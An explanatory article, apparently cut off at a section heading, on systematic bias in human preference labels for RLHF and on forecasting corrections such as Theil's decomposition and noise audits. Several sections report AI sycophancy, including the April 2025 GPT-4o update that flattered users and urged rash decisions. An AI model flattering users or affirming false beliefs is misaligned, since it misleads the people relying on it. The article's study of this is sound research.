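# Statistically correcting systematic bias in human preference judgments used to train AI

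## Human preference judgments in AI training and the errors they contain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its answers. A *rater*, who may be a contractor or a user clicking in a chat window, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Each mark is called a *preference label*. A developer collects many thousands of these labels and adjusts the model to produce more of what raters preferred. The method is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can pick the better of two answers without much trouble.

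Developers still use human preference judgments to train AI models. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers do to improve its models. Developers also use AI-generated labels, and according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

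Raters' random errors largely cancel out over a large dataset, but a model trained on their labels learns their systematic errors. Forecasters faced this problem long before AI developers did, because experts who predict sales or inflation can also err consistently in one direction, and forecasting researchers developed statistical corrections for it. How far those corrections apply to preference labels depends on what a label is and how it is used.

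### From a rater's screen to a changed model

Lambert reproduces one of the earliest labeling screens, from Anthropic's first work on its Claude models. The rater talks with the model, receives two candidate replies, and compares them on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The developers then kept only which reply the rater preferred and discarded how strong the preference was. The preferred reply only has to beat the other one, so both may be wrong.

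*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this process that produced InstructGPT, an OpenAI model released before ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses could yield 36 labels, one for each pair, and the team had rankings for some 33,000 prompts.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks what other structures can be seen from there. Response A accepts the premise and offers a list, while Response B explains that nobody can see the Wall from the Moon. The rater chooses A, either because it seems friendlier or because they share the misconception.

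To use that click, a developer needs a link between choices and scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so, as Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

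The scores come from a *reward model*, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Developers train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the labels. If the reward model currently scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7, the formula gives A a 38% chance of winning. When the rater chooses A, the training step raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to the 62% probability the model had given B. A single label changes the scores very little, but if raters pick the agreeing response in 60% of the pairs where one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the best fit to their choices scores the agreeing response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

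Next the developer trains the *policy*, the model that people will actually talk to. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this process would drive the policy toward strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The quantity they maximize is

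average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the purpose: the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It takes each response's original probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

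The penalty limits movement in general and does not specifically correct a bias in the labels. In the Great Wall example, raters favor agreeing responses over correcting ones 60–40. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing responses get one score and all correcting responses get a score 0.41 points lower. If the starting model accepts the false premise 20% of the time, the trained policy accepts it 27% of the time with β at 1, 56% with β at 0.25, and about 94% with β at 0.1.

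*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. It proves that under light training pressure, sycophancy rises when the reward model on average scores agreeing responses above correcting ones. Under heavier pressure, the outcome depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses of each kind. To measure how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the top scorer, sycophancy increased with the number of samples on those prompts and decreased on the others. The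 proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, which no developer has, but the sampling experiment does not, and its results went in the direction the proofs predict.

Direct preference optimization does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that a response's score is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels within a pair. With this score in the Bradley-Terry formula, the labels can train the policy directly. The method has become a standard alternative for models whose weights are public, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). It does not protect against biased labels, since it pursues the same objective with one stage fewer.

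### Which errors average out

We assume for now that one response in each pair is better. A label can then be wrong because of random or systematic error. *Random error* has no consistent direction, so it averages out over many judgments. *Systematic error* pushes labels in the same direction in similar cases.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reports an example of random error in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of AI responses. One rater scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a scale with a maximum of 100. The exchange contained little to judge, since the user only typed "Hello" and the model greeted them and offered help. This case is extreme, but in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items where the same rater had scored both, the scores differed by 15 points or more.

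Raters' preference for responses that agree with the user is a well-documented systematic error. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. The effect remained after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. An agreeable response may feel kinder even to a rater who knows better, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will favor the response that repeats it.

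If we do not assume that one response is better, there can also be *legitimate disagreement*, in which raters differ and nobody has made a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. Raters may also interpret their instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater may give the same answers when tested twice, so a consistency check will not reveal that they are judging different things.

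A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) models random and systematic error in different ways. It represents each response as a list of 20 numbers and uses a fixed set of weights to calculate the response's true quality from that list. To model random error, it adds a new random amount to the quality difference for each pair of responses. To model systematic error, it uses a biased labeler whose weights differ from the true ones by a fixed amount in some direction. This labeler involves no randomness, so if it mislabels a pair once, it will do so every time.

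Collecting more labels for a pair of responses makes the majority vote more accurate if each independent rater is more likely than not to pick the better response, and less accurate if each is more likely to pick the worse one. With 101 raters who each have a 0.55 chance of picking the better response, the majority picks it about 84% of the time (the binomial probability of 51 or more correct picks). If each has a 0.45 chance, the majority picks it only about 16% of the time. With 1,001 raters, these figures become more than 99.9% and less than 0.1%. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785, but the case where each juror is more likely to be wrong than right gets less attention.

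Few training sets contain 101 labels on one pair, but a reward model pools similar pairs, so roughly the same reasoning applies to all the pairs that set a friendly falsehood against a correction. A larger dataset then gives a more precise estimate of the raters' bias. Real raters also share instructions and often a culture, so their judgments are not independent, and extra labels help less than the calculation suggests even when most raters are right.

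A high rate of agreement among raters does not establish whether they are right more than half the time. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all raters judge independently and have the same chance of being right, that rate is equally consistent with a chance of about 84% and a chance of about 16%.

When people legitimately disagree, more labels measure the split in opinion more precisely but can't correct it, because a difference of taste is not an error. A majority vote then discards the minority's view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews earlier work that found majority voting can under-represent some social groups in this way.

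In real data, random error and systematic bias are not always separate, because raters who score inconsistently can shift the pooled average in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which raters score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, whereas purely random error would have left the two averages the same. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

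### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them toward rash decisions. OpenAI responded on April 27 by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

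The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. These clicks rate single responses rather than compare two, but they play the same role in training. OpenAI wrote that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check," and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses." OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the clicks probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

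OpenAI's checks before release also failed. The company ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and the results looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times, adds that users preferred the responses of the standout candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. The A/B tests measured users' immediate liking, as did the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, and a test that shares the training signal's bias will tend to favor whatever that bias produced.

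In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI conceded that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But some users protested when OpenAI set February 13, 2026, as the date for retiring GPT-4o, in part because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Whether their liking for the old model counts as an error or a legitimate preference depends on what one thinks a thumbs-up is evidence of.

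### Ratings as forecasts

A rater's judgment is often a prediction, like a sales forecast that can later be checked against actual sales. A rater who calls one piece of code better is predicting, among other things, that it will run, and one who prefers a piece of medical advice is predicting that following it will turn out well. The *outcome* is the later or independently established fact that the judgment is about, and the rater seldom sees it. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to mark responses as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used," and asked about visible features such as violent content instead. Their contractors also had to guess what each prompt's writer had wanted. OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction likewise replaces an immediate reaction with a later outcome as the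 goal.

The comparison with forecasting is imperfect because a forecast is usually a number, while a preference label records only which of two responses the rater preferred. A sales forecast for June can also be checked against June's actual sales, but for many prompts, such as a request for a poem, there may never be an outcome to check the label against.

Where outcomes exist, forecasting research offers three tools. The economist Henri Theil's decomposition splits the error in past judgments into error from judgments that are too high or too low on average, error from judgments that spread too widely or too narrowly, and a random remainder. *Theil's correction* fits the line outcome = a + b × judgment to past cases and replaces each new judgment with the value on that line. *Judgmental bootstrapping*, which can be built without outcomes, regresses a judge's past judgments on measurable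 features of the cases, such as response length, and uses the resulting formula in place of the judge.

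## Separating mean bias, slope bias and random error

Theil's decomposition starts from the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between judgments and outcomes. Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, and it makes one large gap count more than several small ones that add up to the same size.

Suppose a rater reads four programs and guesses what percentage of its tests each will pass. The guesses are 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the programs actually pass 45, 35, 65 and 55. The errors (outcome minus judgment) are 5, −25, −15 and −45, so the mean squared error is 725. Nobody could tell from that number alone whether the rater is too generous, exaggerates the differences between programs, or has little idea which programs work. Theil (1966), in *Applied economic forecasting*, split the mean squared error into three parts, one for each of these faults.

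Let A stand for the outcomes and J for the judgments, with means mA and mJ, standard deviations sA and sJ, and correlation r. The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

mean squared error = (mA − mJ)² + Var(A − J).

The variance of a difference depends on both spreads and on the correlation:

Var(A − J) = sA² + sJ² − 2·r·sA·sJ.

The last step is to add r²·sA² and subtract it again. Three of the resulting terms, sJ² − 2·r·sA·sJ + r²·sA², form the perfect square (sJ − r·sA)², and sA² − r²·sA² is left over. The result is

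mean squared error = (mA − mJ)² + (sJ − r·sA)² + (1 − r²)·sA².

The derivation requires no assumptions about how the rater thinks or how the errors are distributed. For the four programs, outcomes have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 11.2, judgments have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 22.4, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Mean bias contributes 400, slope bias 245 and random error 80, for a total of 725.

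### What each term measures

The first term is *mean bias*. The rater guesses 20 points too high on average, and 20 squared is 400.

The second term is *slope bias*, which Theil called regression bias. It compares the spread of the judgments with r·sA, the part of the outcomes' spread that the judgments track. Unless the correlation is perfect, good judgments should therefore vary less than the outcomes do. A rater who can't fully predict a program's results should keep guesses closer to the average than the results will be. Here the guesses have a standard deviation of 22.4, but their correlation with the outcomes justifies only 6.7.

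The name makes more sense once we fit a straight line, outcome = a + b × judgment, by least squares. Its slope b equals r·sA/sJ, so the second term can also be written as (1 − b)²·sJ². Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) used this form in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. For the four programs, b is 0.3, so when the rater scores two programs 10 points apart, their results differ by about 3 points on average. The judgments are spread too widely if b is below 1 and too narrowly if it is above 1.

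The slope depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Predicting the rater's guesses from the test results would give a slope of 1.2 on the same data, which could make the problem look much smaller. Mincer and Zarnowitz predicted outcomes from forecasts because the forecasts come first, and anyone who wants to improve a judgment also has the judgment before the outcome.

The third term is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the fitted line. Theil's method counts this as *random error*, although the calculation doesn't show that the error is random.

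Mean bias, slope bias and random error are all visible in a plot with judgments on the horizontal axis, outcomes on the vertical axis, and a diagonal where the two are equal. With random error alone, the points scatter around the diagonal. Mean bias shifts all the points above or below it, and slope bias tilts the line fitted to them. If the judgments are right on average but spread too widely, the fitted line is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it at the mean, so high judgments are too high and low ones too low. Theil's correction, the subject of the next section, removes the shift and the tilt but not the scatter.

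### Blanc's four illustrations

*Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* (Blanc, 2016) illustrates the decomposition with four sets of forecasts for a short time series.

| Illustration from Blanc | Mean bias | Slope bias | Random error | Mean squared error | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.00 + 1.00 × J |
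| Mean bias added | 1.000 | 0 | 0.475 | 1.475 | 1.00 + 1.00 × J |
| Slope bias, no mean bias | 0 | 0.190 | 0.285 | 0.475 | 0.00 + 1.09 × J |
| Both biases | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.500 | 1.665 | 1.10 + 1.10 × J |

Every forecast in the second set is 1 unit lower than in the first. The scatter stays the same, and the shift adds exactly 1 squared to the total.

The first and third sets have the same mean squared error, 0.475, so they would tie in a ranking by overall accuracy. But slope bias, which a straight-line correction could remove, makes up 40% of the error in the third set and none in the first. The third set's slope of 1.09 is only slightly off, but it accounts for so much of the error because the forecasts otherwise follow the outcomes very closely. Blanc describes these forecasts as overestimating the large values, but a slope above 1 implies the reverse, that the outcomes lie farther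 from zero than the forecasts do.

Blanc considers the fourth set closest to real forecasts. Its error is 1.665, of which 1.000 (about 60%) is mean bias, 0.165 (about 10%) is slope bias and 0.500 (about 30%) is random error. The intercept of its fitted line is 1.10, although the forecasts are only 1.00 too low on average. When the slope differs from 1, the intercept doesn't equal the average error, so it doesn't measure mean bias.

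Forecasters differ a good deal in their mix of errors. Mincer and Zarnowitz split the errors in anonymous business forecasts of the US economy for 1953 to 1963 into mean bias, slope bias and random error. Forecaster E underestimated gross national product by about $11 billion on average. Mean bias made up 39% of E's squared error and slope bias 5%. For forecaster G, mean bias made up under 5% and slope bias 55%. Adding a constant to every forecast would have helped E but done almost nothing for G.

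Each of these percentages comes from 11 annual forecasts, and a small sample produces apparent bias even where there is none. Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that a sample's average error is never exactly zero and its slope is never exactly 1. If a judge has no systematic error, and the errors are independent and equally variable, the first two terms will still make up 2/n of the squared error on average in a sample of n cases, which is 18% for 11 cases and 0.4% for 500. In most of their series, Mincer and Zarnowitz did reject the hypothesis that the forecasts had neither kind of bias, though at the lenient 10% level.

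### Other ways to split an error

Theil also proposed a second split, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Least Squares Prediction* gives both. The second split keeps the first term but replaces the other two with (sJ − sA)² and 2·(1 − r)·sA·sJ. For the four programs, the terms are 400, 125 and 200, which again total 725. The middle term is zero when judgments vary as much as outcomes, but any imperfect judge's judgments should vary less than that. The term would therefore penalize a cautious rater whose judgments have exactly the right spread.

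The *bias–variance trade-off* in machine learning sounds similar but concerns a model fitted to data. Suppose a reward model is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of labels from the same raters. Its variance is how much its predictions for the same response change between training runs. Its bias is how far the average of those predictions is from the relationship it is supposed to learn. Blanc gives the extreme case of a model with no adjustable parameters, which has no variance because its predictions never change with the sample, but is systematically wrong. More flexible models usually have less bias and more variance.

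Theil's split compares one fixed set of judgments with the actual outcomes, so it involves no retraining. In machine learning, a reward model's bias is its distance from the raters' behavior. Both its bias and its variance could therefore fall almost to zero while its scores still contained every misjudgment the raters share.

Many outcomes in AI training have only two values: the code runs or it doesn't, the medical claim is true or false. A judgment about such an outcome can be a probability, and the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared error when outcomes are coded 1 and 0. Its best-known split is the one that Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, refer to as the Murphy decomposition:

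Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

We group the cases by stated probability. *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* is f × (1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, and it does not depend on the judge.

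Suppose a reward model gives the first response a 90% chance of being better in half of a set of pairs, and a 50% chance in the other half. Careful checks then show that the first response was better in 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. The calibration error is 0.02, the resolution 0.01 and the uncertainty 0.24, so the score is 0.25. Giving a 50% chance for every pair would also have scored 0.25. The reward model's probabilities are useful because they separate the two groups, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit.

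Theil's formula, applied to the same numbers, gives 0.01 for mean bias, 0.01 for slope bias and 0.23 for random error. The first two add up to the calibration error because a straight line can pass through two groups exactly. With more groups it usually can't, and the calibration error then also includes departures from the line that Theil's formula would count as random. Calibration is therefore the more sensitive check for yes/no outcomes with enough cases in each group. It needs probabilities, though, and a single preference label records only a choice, so the probability has to come from a reward model or from the share of raters who chose each response.

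### Noise between raters and within one rater

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, wrote the mean squared error as bias² + noise², where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. This is the first step of Theil's derivation. When many people judge the same case, the outcome is constant, so the spread of their errors equals the spread of their judgments. As Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an organization can therefore measure its noise without knowing the correct answer. In one such audit, executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters' judgments to vary by about 10%, but the figure was closer to 55%. A noise audit can't detect an error that everybody shares, whereas Theil's split can if the outcomes are known.

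The book calls the variation among interchangeable judges *system noise*. According to *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the scheme to cancer radiotherapy, system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². *Level noise* is the difference between judges' averages, as when one doctor consistently outlines larger areas for treatment than a colleague. *Pattern noise* is the remaining variation, which arises because judges react differently to particular cases. Some of it is stable, and some is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who always sends farmers with chest pain for a heart scan because he once missed a diagnosis in a farmer, which is stable pattern noise. If he sends another patient home with a "muscle strain" because the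 clinic is running late, that is occasion noise.

The same error can be bias in one analysis and noise in another. Suppose two raters score answers that all deserve 50, and one always gives 60 while the other always gives 40. Theil's split shows a mean bias of 10 points for each rater but none for their average, while a noise audit of the pair shows level noise of 10 points. Similarly, a preference for agreeable answers is bias in the pooled data to the extent that all raters share it, and noise to the extent that some have more of it than others.

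*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applied the scheme to labels used for testing AI. Annotators judged, for instance, whether short sentences were plausible. Noise in their labels moved ChatGPT's estimated score by more than 4 percent. The audit follows the book in measuring level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. Its measures of pattern noise are less convincing. The first is the standard deviation of the average label for each sentence, which is 0.49 even if all annotators agree on which 60 of 100 sentences are plausible. Kejriwal and colleagues noticed this and instead used the standard deviation, across sentences, of the disagreement on each one. But that is zero whenever annotators disagree to the same degree on every sentence, even if they split evenly on each one.

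To isolate occasion noise, researchers have to show the same rater the same case twice. Ghafouri and colleagues approximated this with existing data from PRISM. The median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. The prompts were not identical, however, so raters may have had good reasons for some of those differences.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a cleaner test. Its participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had originally found one answer much better (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they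 had found it slightly better (58.6%).

If every repeat was a choice between the two answers, and a rater picks their usual favorite with the same probability each time, 68% self-agreement means that probability is 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two raters with identical tastes and this much occasion noise would also agree with each other only 68% of the time, so disagreement between raters is weak evidence that their tastes differ.

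The sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 77%, and they came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be chance, although it is in the expected direction. The researchers nevertheless relied on it in deciding to test their models only on the "much better" pairs. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie. The participants were judging answers written for themselves, and those judgments may be harder or easier to repeat than a contractor's judgment of answers to a stranger's question.

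Still, a similar rate would not be unusual for human judgment. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons considered the same 19 cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed.

### What ends up in the random term

Occasion noise adds to slope bias as well as to random error, Theil's third term. Suppose a rater who was always well rested and attentive would make judgments with exactly the right spread, a variance of 100. Passing moods add random variation with a variance of 25. The judgments now vary more than their information justifies, and the slope falls from 1 to 100/125, or 0.8. Of the 25 units of added error, 5 appear as slope bias and 20 as random error. In the extreme case, which Blanc mentions, judgments have no correlation with outcomes, and their entire variance counts as slope bias. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a rater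 habitually exaggerates. Averaging several judgments of the same case would bring the slope closer to 1 if noise is the cause, but would do little if the cause is habit.

The third term also includes error that no rater could avoid. Mincer and Zarnowitz describe outcomes as partly caused by random shocks, which even the best possible forecast would miss. For example, whether advice turns out well may depend on events that nobody could have foreseen from reading it.

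Finally, the third term can contain systematic error. The formula counts error as systematic only if it is constant or varies linearly with the judgment itself, and it treats every other pattern as random. Suppose a rater gives four answers scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 when they deserve 3, 3, 5 and 9. The rater is 1 point too low at both ends and 1 point too high in the middle, and would make the same errors again. But the errors average zero and have no linear relation to the scores, so mean bias and slope bias are both zero and the whole mean squared error of 1 falls in the third term. Mincer and Zarnowitz noted that a curved plot would reveal this kind of error, but that curvature is hard to establish in small samples.

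A plot of outcomes against judgments may not reveal a systematic error that depends on something other than the judgment itself. A rater may overrate one kind of response and underrate another that gets the same score, and both errors will look like scatter around the line. In this way, a consistent bias toward long responses can be mistaken for random error.

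## Correcting judgments by regressing outcomes on them

Theil's correction has three steps:

1. Collect past cases that have both a judgment and an outcome.
2. Fit the line outcome = a + b × judgment by least squares. The slope is b = r·sA/sJ, and the intercept is a = mA − b·mJ.
3. Replace each new judgment J with a + b × J.

For the rater who guessed that four programs would pass 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of their tests, the slope is 0.3 and the intercept is 50 − 0.3 × 70 = 29. The corrected guesses are 41, 47, 53 and 59. The programs actually passed 45, 35, 65 and 55 percent, so the mean squared error falls from 725 to 80, which is the random error in the decomposition. If the same rater guesses 90 for a fifth program, the corrected guess is 56.

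### Why only the random error remains

We assume for now that a and b are known exactly and that r is positive. The corrected judgments are C = a + b × J, and we apply the decomposition to C instead of J.

The mean of C is a + b·mJ. Since a = mA − b·mJ, this equals mA, so the mean bias is zero.

The standard deviation of C is b·sJ, which equals r·sA. C is an increasing linear function of the judgments, so its correlation with the outcomes is still r. The slope bias is therefore (r·sA − r·sA)² = 0.

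The random error, (1 − r²)·sA², contains only the correlation and the spread of the outcomes. The correction changes neither, so this term stays as it was. (If r is negative, so is b, and the correction turns the judgments upside down. The correlation becomes positive and the result is the same.)

When b is positive, the correction also leaves the order of the judgments unchanged. The rater above still ranks the second program over the first, although the first passed more tests. The correction only reduces the gap between the two guesses from 20 points to 6. Leaving the order unchanged is a serious limitation for preference labels, because they record only the order.

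On the cases used to fit the line, the correction can never increase the mean squared error. Least squares chooses the line with the lowest mean squared error, and the candidates include a = 0, b = 1, which leaves every judgment unchanged. An improvement on those cases is therefore no evidence that the correction works. The correction has to reduce the error on cases that were not used to fit the line.

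### How many past cases the correction needs

In practice nobody knows a and b, and a line fitted to a small sample may be well off. If the estimated slope differs from the true one by d, the corrected judgments have an extra squared error of d²·sJ². Blanc works out what this costs when judgments and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. Averaged over all the samples of n cases that one might have drawn, the extra error is (1 − r²)·sA²/(n − 3), so

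expected error after correction = (1 + 1/(n − 3))·(1 − r²)·sA².

Without the correction, the error is the systematic error (mean bias plus slope bias) plus the random error. The correction removes the systematic error and adds the random error divided by n − 3. It therefore pays, on average, when

n > 3 + random error / systematic error.

This formula somewhat underestimates the expected error because it includes only the error in the slope. The intercept is also an estimate, based on the sample's averages, and including its error multiplies the expected error by a further 1 + 1/n. The total penalty is then about 2/n instead of 1/n for large samples, and the minimum sample size roughly doubles when the bias is weak.

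Suppose two raters guess test results. Both raters' guesses have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes and a random error of 80. The strongly biased rater, like the one above, also has a systematic error of 645, for a total error of 725. The weakly biased rater guesses 1 point too high on average, and the guesses have a standard deviation of 7.7 when it should be 6.7. This adds 1 of mean bias and 1 of slope bias, for a total error of 82.

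For the strongly biased rater, the ratio of random to systematic error is 0.12, and four past cases are enough for correction to help on average. For the weakly biased rater, the ratio is 40, and Blanc's formula requires more than 43 cases. The version of the formula that includes the intercept, which the table uses, requires 83.

| Past cases | Expected error after correction | Change for the strongly biased rater (725 before) | Change for the weakly biased rater (82 before) |
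|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.6 | −86% | +23% |
| 20 | 88.9 | −88% | +8% |
| 100 | 81.6 | −89% | −0.4% |
| 500 | 80.3 | −89% | −2% |

The correction removes every difference between the two raters, so both end up with the same error. Even with unlimited data, it would reduce the weakly biased rater's error only from 82 to 80. With 10 cases, however, the correction could easily add more error than that.

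Blanc concludes that 10 to 20 cases are enough in most practical settings. Including the intercept's error raises that range to about 17 to 37. Blanc also recommends a generous margin, because real data often contain more extreme values than a normal distribution does, and these make the fitted line less stable.

A single extreme outcome can tilt a least-squares line considerably, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. One remedy is to minimize the sum of the absolute errors instead. According to Blanc, Utley (2011) found that a more robust fit of this kind could improve Theil's correction of a cell phone company's demand forecasts. This kind of fit protects against unusual outcomes, but an unusually high or low judgment can still pull the line toward it.

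### Results with real forecasts

According to Blanc's summary, Moriarty (1985) corrected a single series of sales forecasts covering six years. The forecasts had a mean bias in four of those years. The correction significantly reduced the mean squared error in two of the four, but not in the other two, when the mean bias was much smaller. The sample-size formula would predict this pattern, though one company's sales are weak evidence for it.

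Elgers and colleagues had much more data. In *Note on Adjustments to Analysts' Earnings Forecasts Based Upon Systematic Cross-Sectional Components* (1995), they corrected stock analysts' forecasts of companies' yearly earnings, 6,302 of them by Blanc's count. They pooled the forecasts for many companies and corrected each year's forecasts with regression lines fitted to earlier years, which removed a substantial part of the systematic error. Adding each company's stock return from the previous year improved accuracy further. Theil's correction alone cannot reduce the random term, but adding another variable can if that variable contains information the judges missed.

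Elgers and colleagues got thousands of cases by pooling, but a developer or a company may have only a few dozen. Shaffer (1998), in *INFORMATION-CONTENT OF FORECAST ERRORS*, studied 33 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of a macroeconomic indicator by a single expert. Blanc reports that the correction reduced the mean squared error by nearly 25%. Shaffer found that simple adjustments improved accuracy on new forecasts even when the bias was only marginally significant.

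Ilmakunnas (1990) had recommended more caution. He examined the policy of testing past performance before deciding whether to correct. According to Blanc, he advised correcting only if the correction was better at a high confidence level, or if there was reason to expect a systematic and persistent bias.

Shaffer's result makes sense because a bias usually has to be larger to reach statistical significance than for correcting it to break even. If the true bias is just large enough for the correction to break even, a standard test at the 5% level will detect it less than a quarter of the time. Somebody who waits for significance will therefore miss many corrections that would have helped. This calculation assumes that the bias stays the same, and Ilmakunnas's advice is more reasonable when the bias might change.

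The correction failed most clearly in a study by Bohara and others (1987), which applied it to forecasts from an American Statistical Association and National Bureau of Economic Research survey of 50 to 60 economic forecasters. The correction substantially increased the errors on new forecasts of all four series tested: gross national product, inflation-adjusted gross national product, a price index, and after-tax corporate profits. Blanc offers two explanations. The survey forecasts were averages of many people's forecasts, so they probably contained less bias than an individual's. All four series also had clear trends, which can distort the fitted line.

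Forecasts from the same survey, now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters, are still hard to improve. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, tried three ways of correcting its forecasts of corporate profits as a share of the economy. The forecasts were clearly biased in past data, but the bias varied over time, and correcting it significantly improved them only when he scored them against the most recently revised figures.

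Paul Goodwin, a forecasting researcher, tested the correction in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions* (1996) and *Correct or combine?* (2000), which Blanc summarizes together. In a laboratory experiment, the correction made students' one-period-ahead forecasts more accurate. The series they forecast included sales promotions, to check whether occasional unusual events would upset the correction. Goodwin also used up to 42 months of sales forecasts by experts at three companies in different industries. The correction improved accuracy at two of the companies, but the improvement was statistically significant at only one. In *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997), an experiment with 100 subjects, he also tried giving recent cases more weight, because the original method can make forecasts less accurate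 by correcting for biases that no longer apply.

The correction worked best where the bias was large and persistent or where researchers could pool many forecasts. It has succeeded with judges as different as students and stock analysts. But most of the company studies cover only a few series, so they can't show how often the correction would fail for a new user.

### When a straight line is not enough

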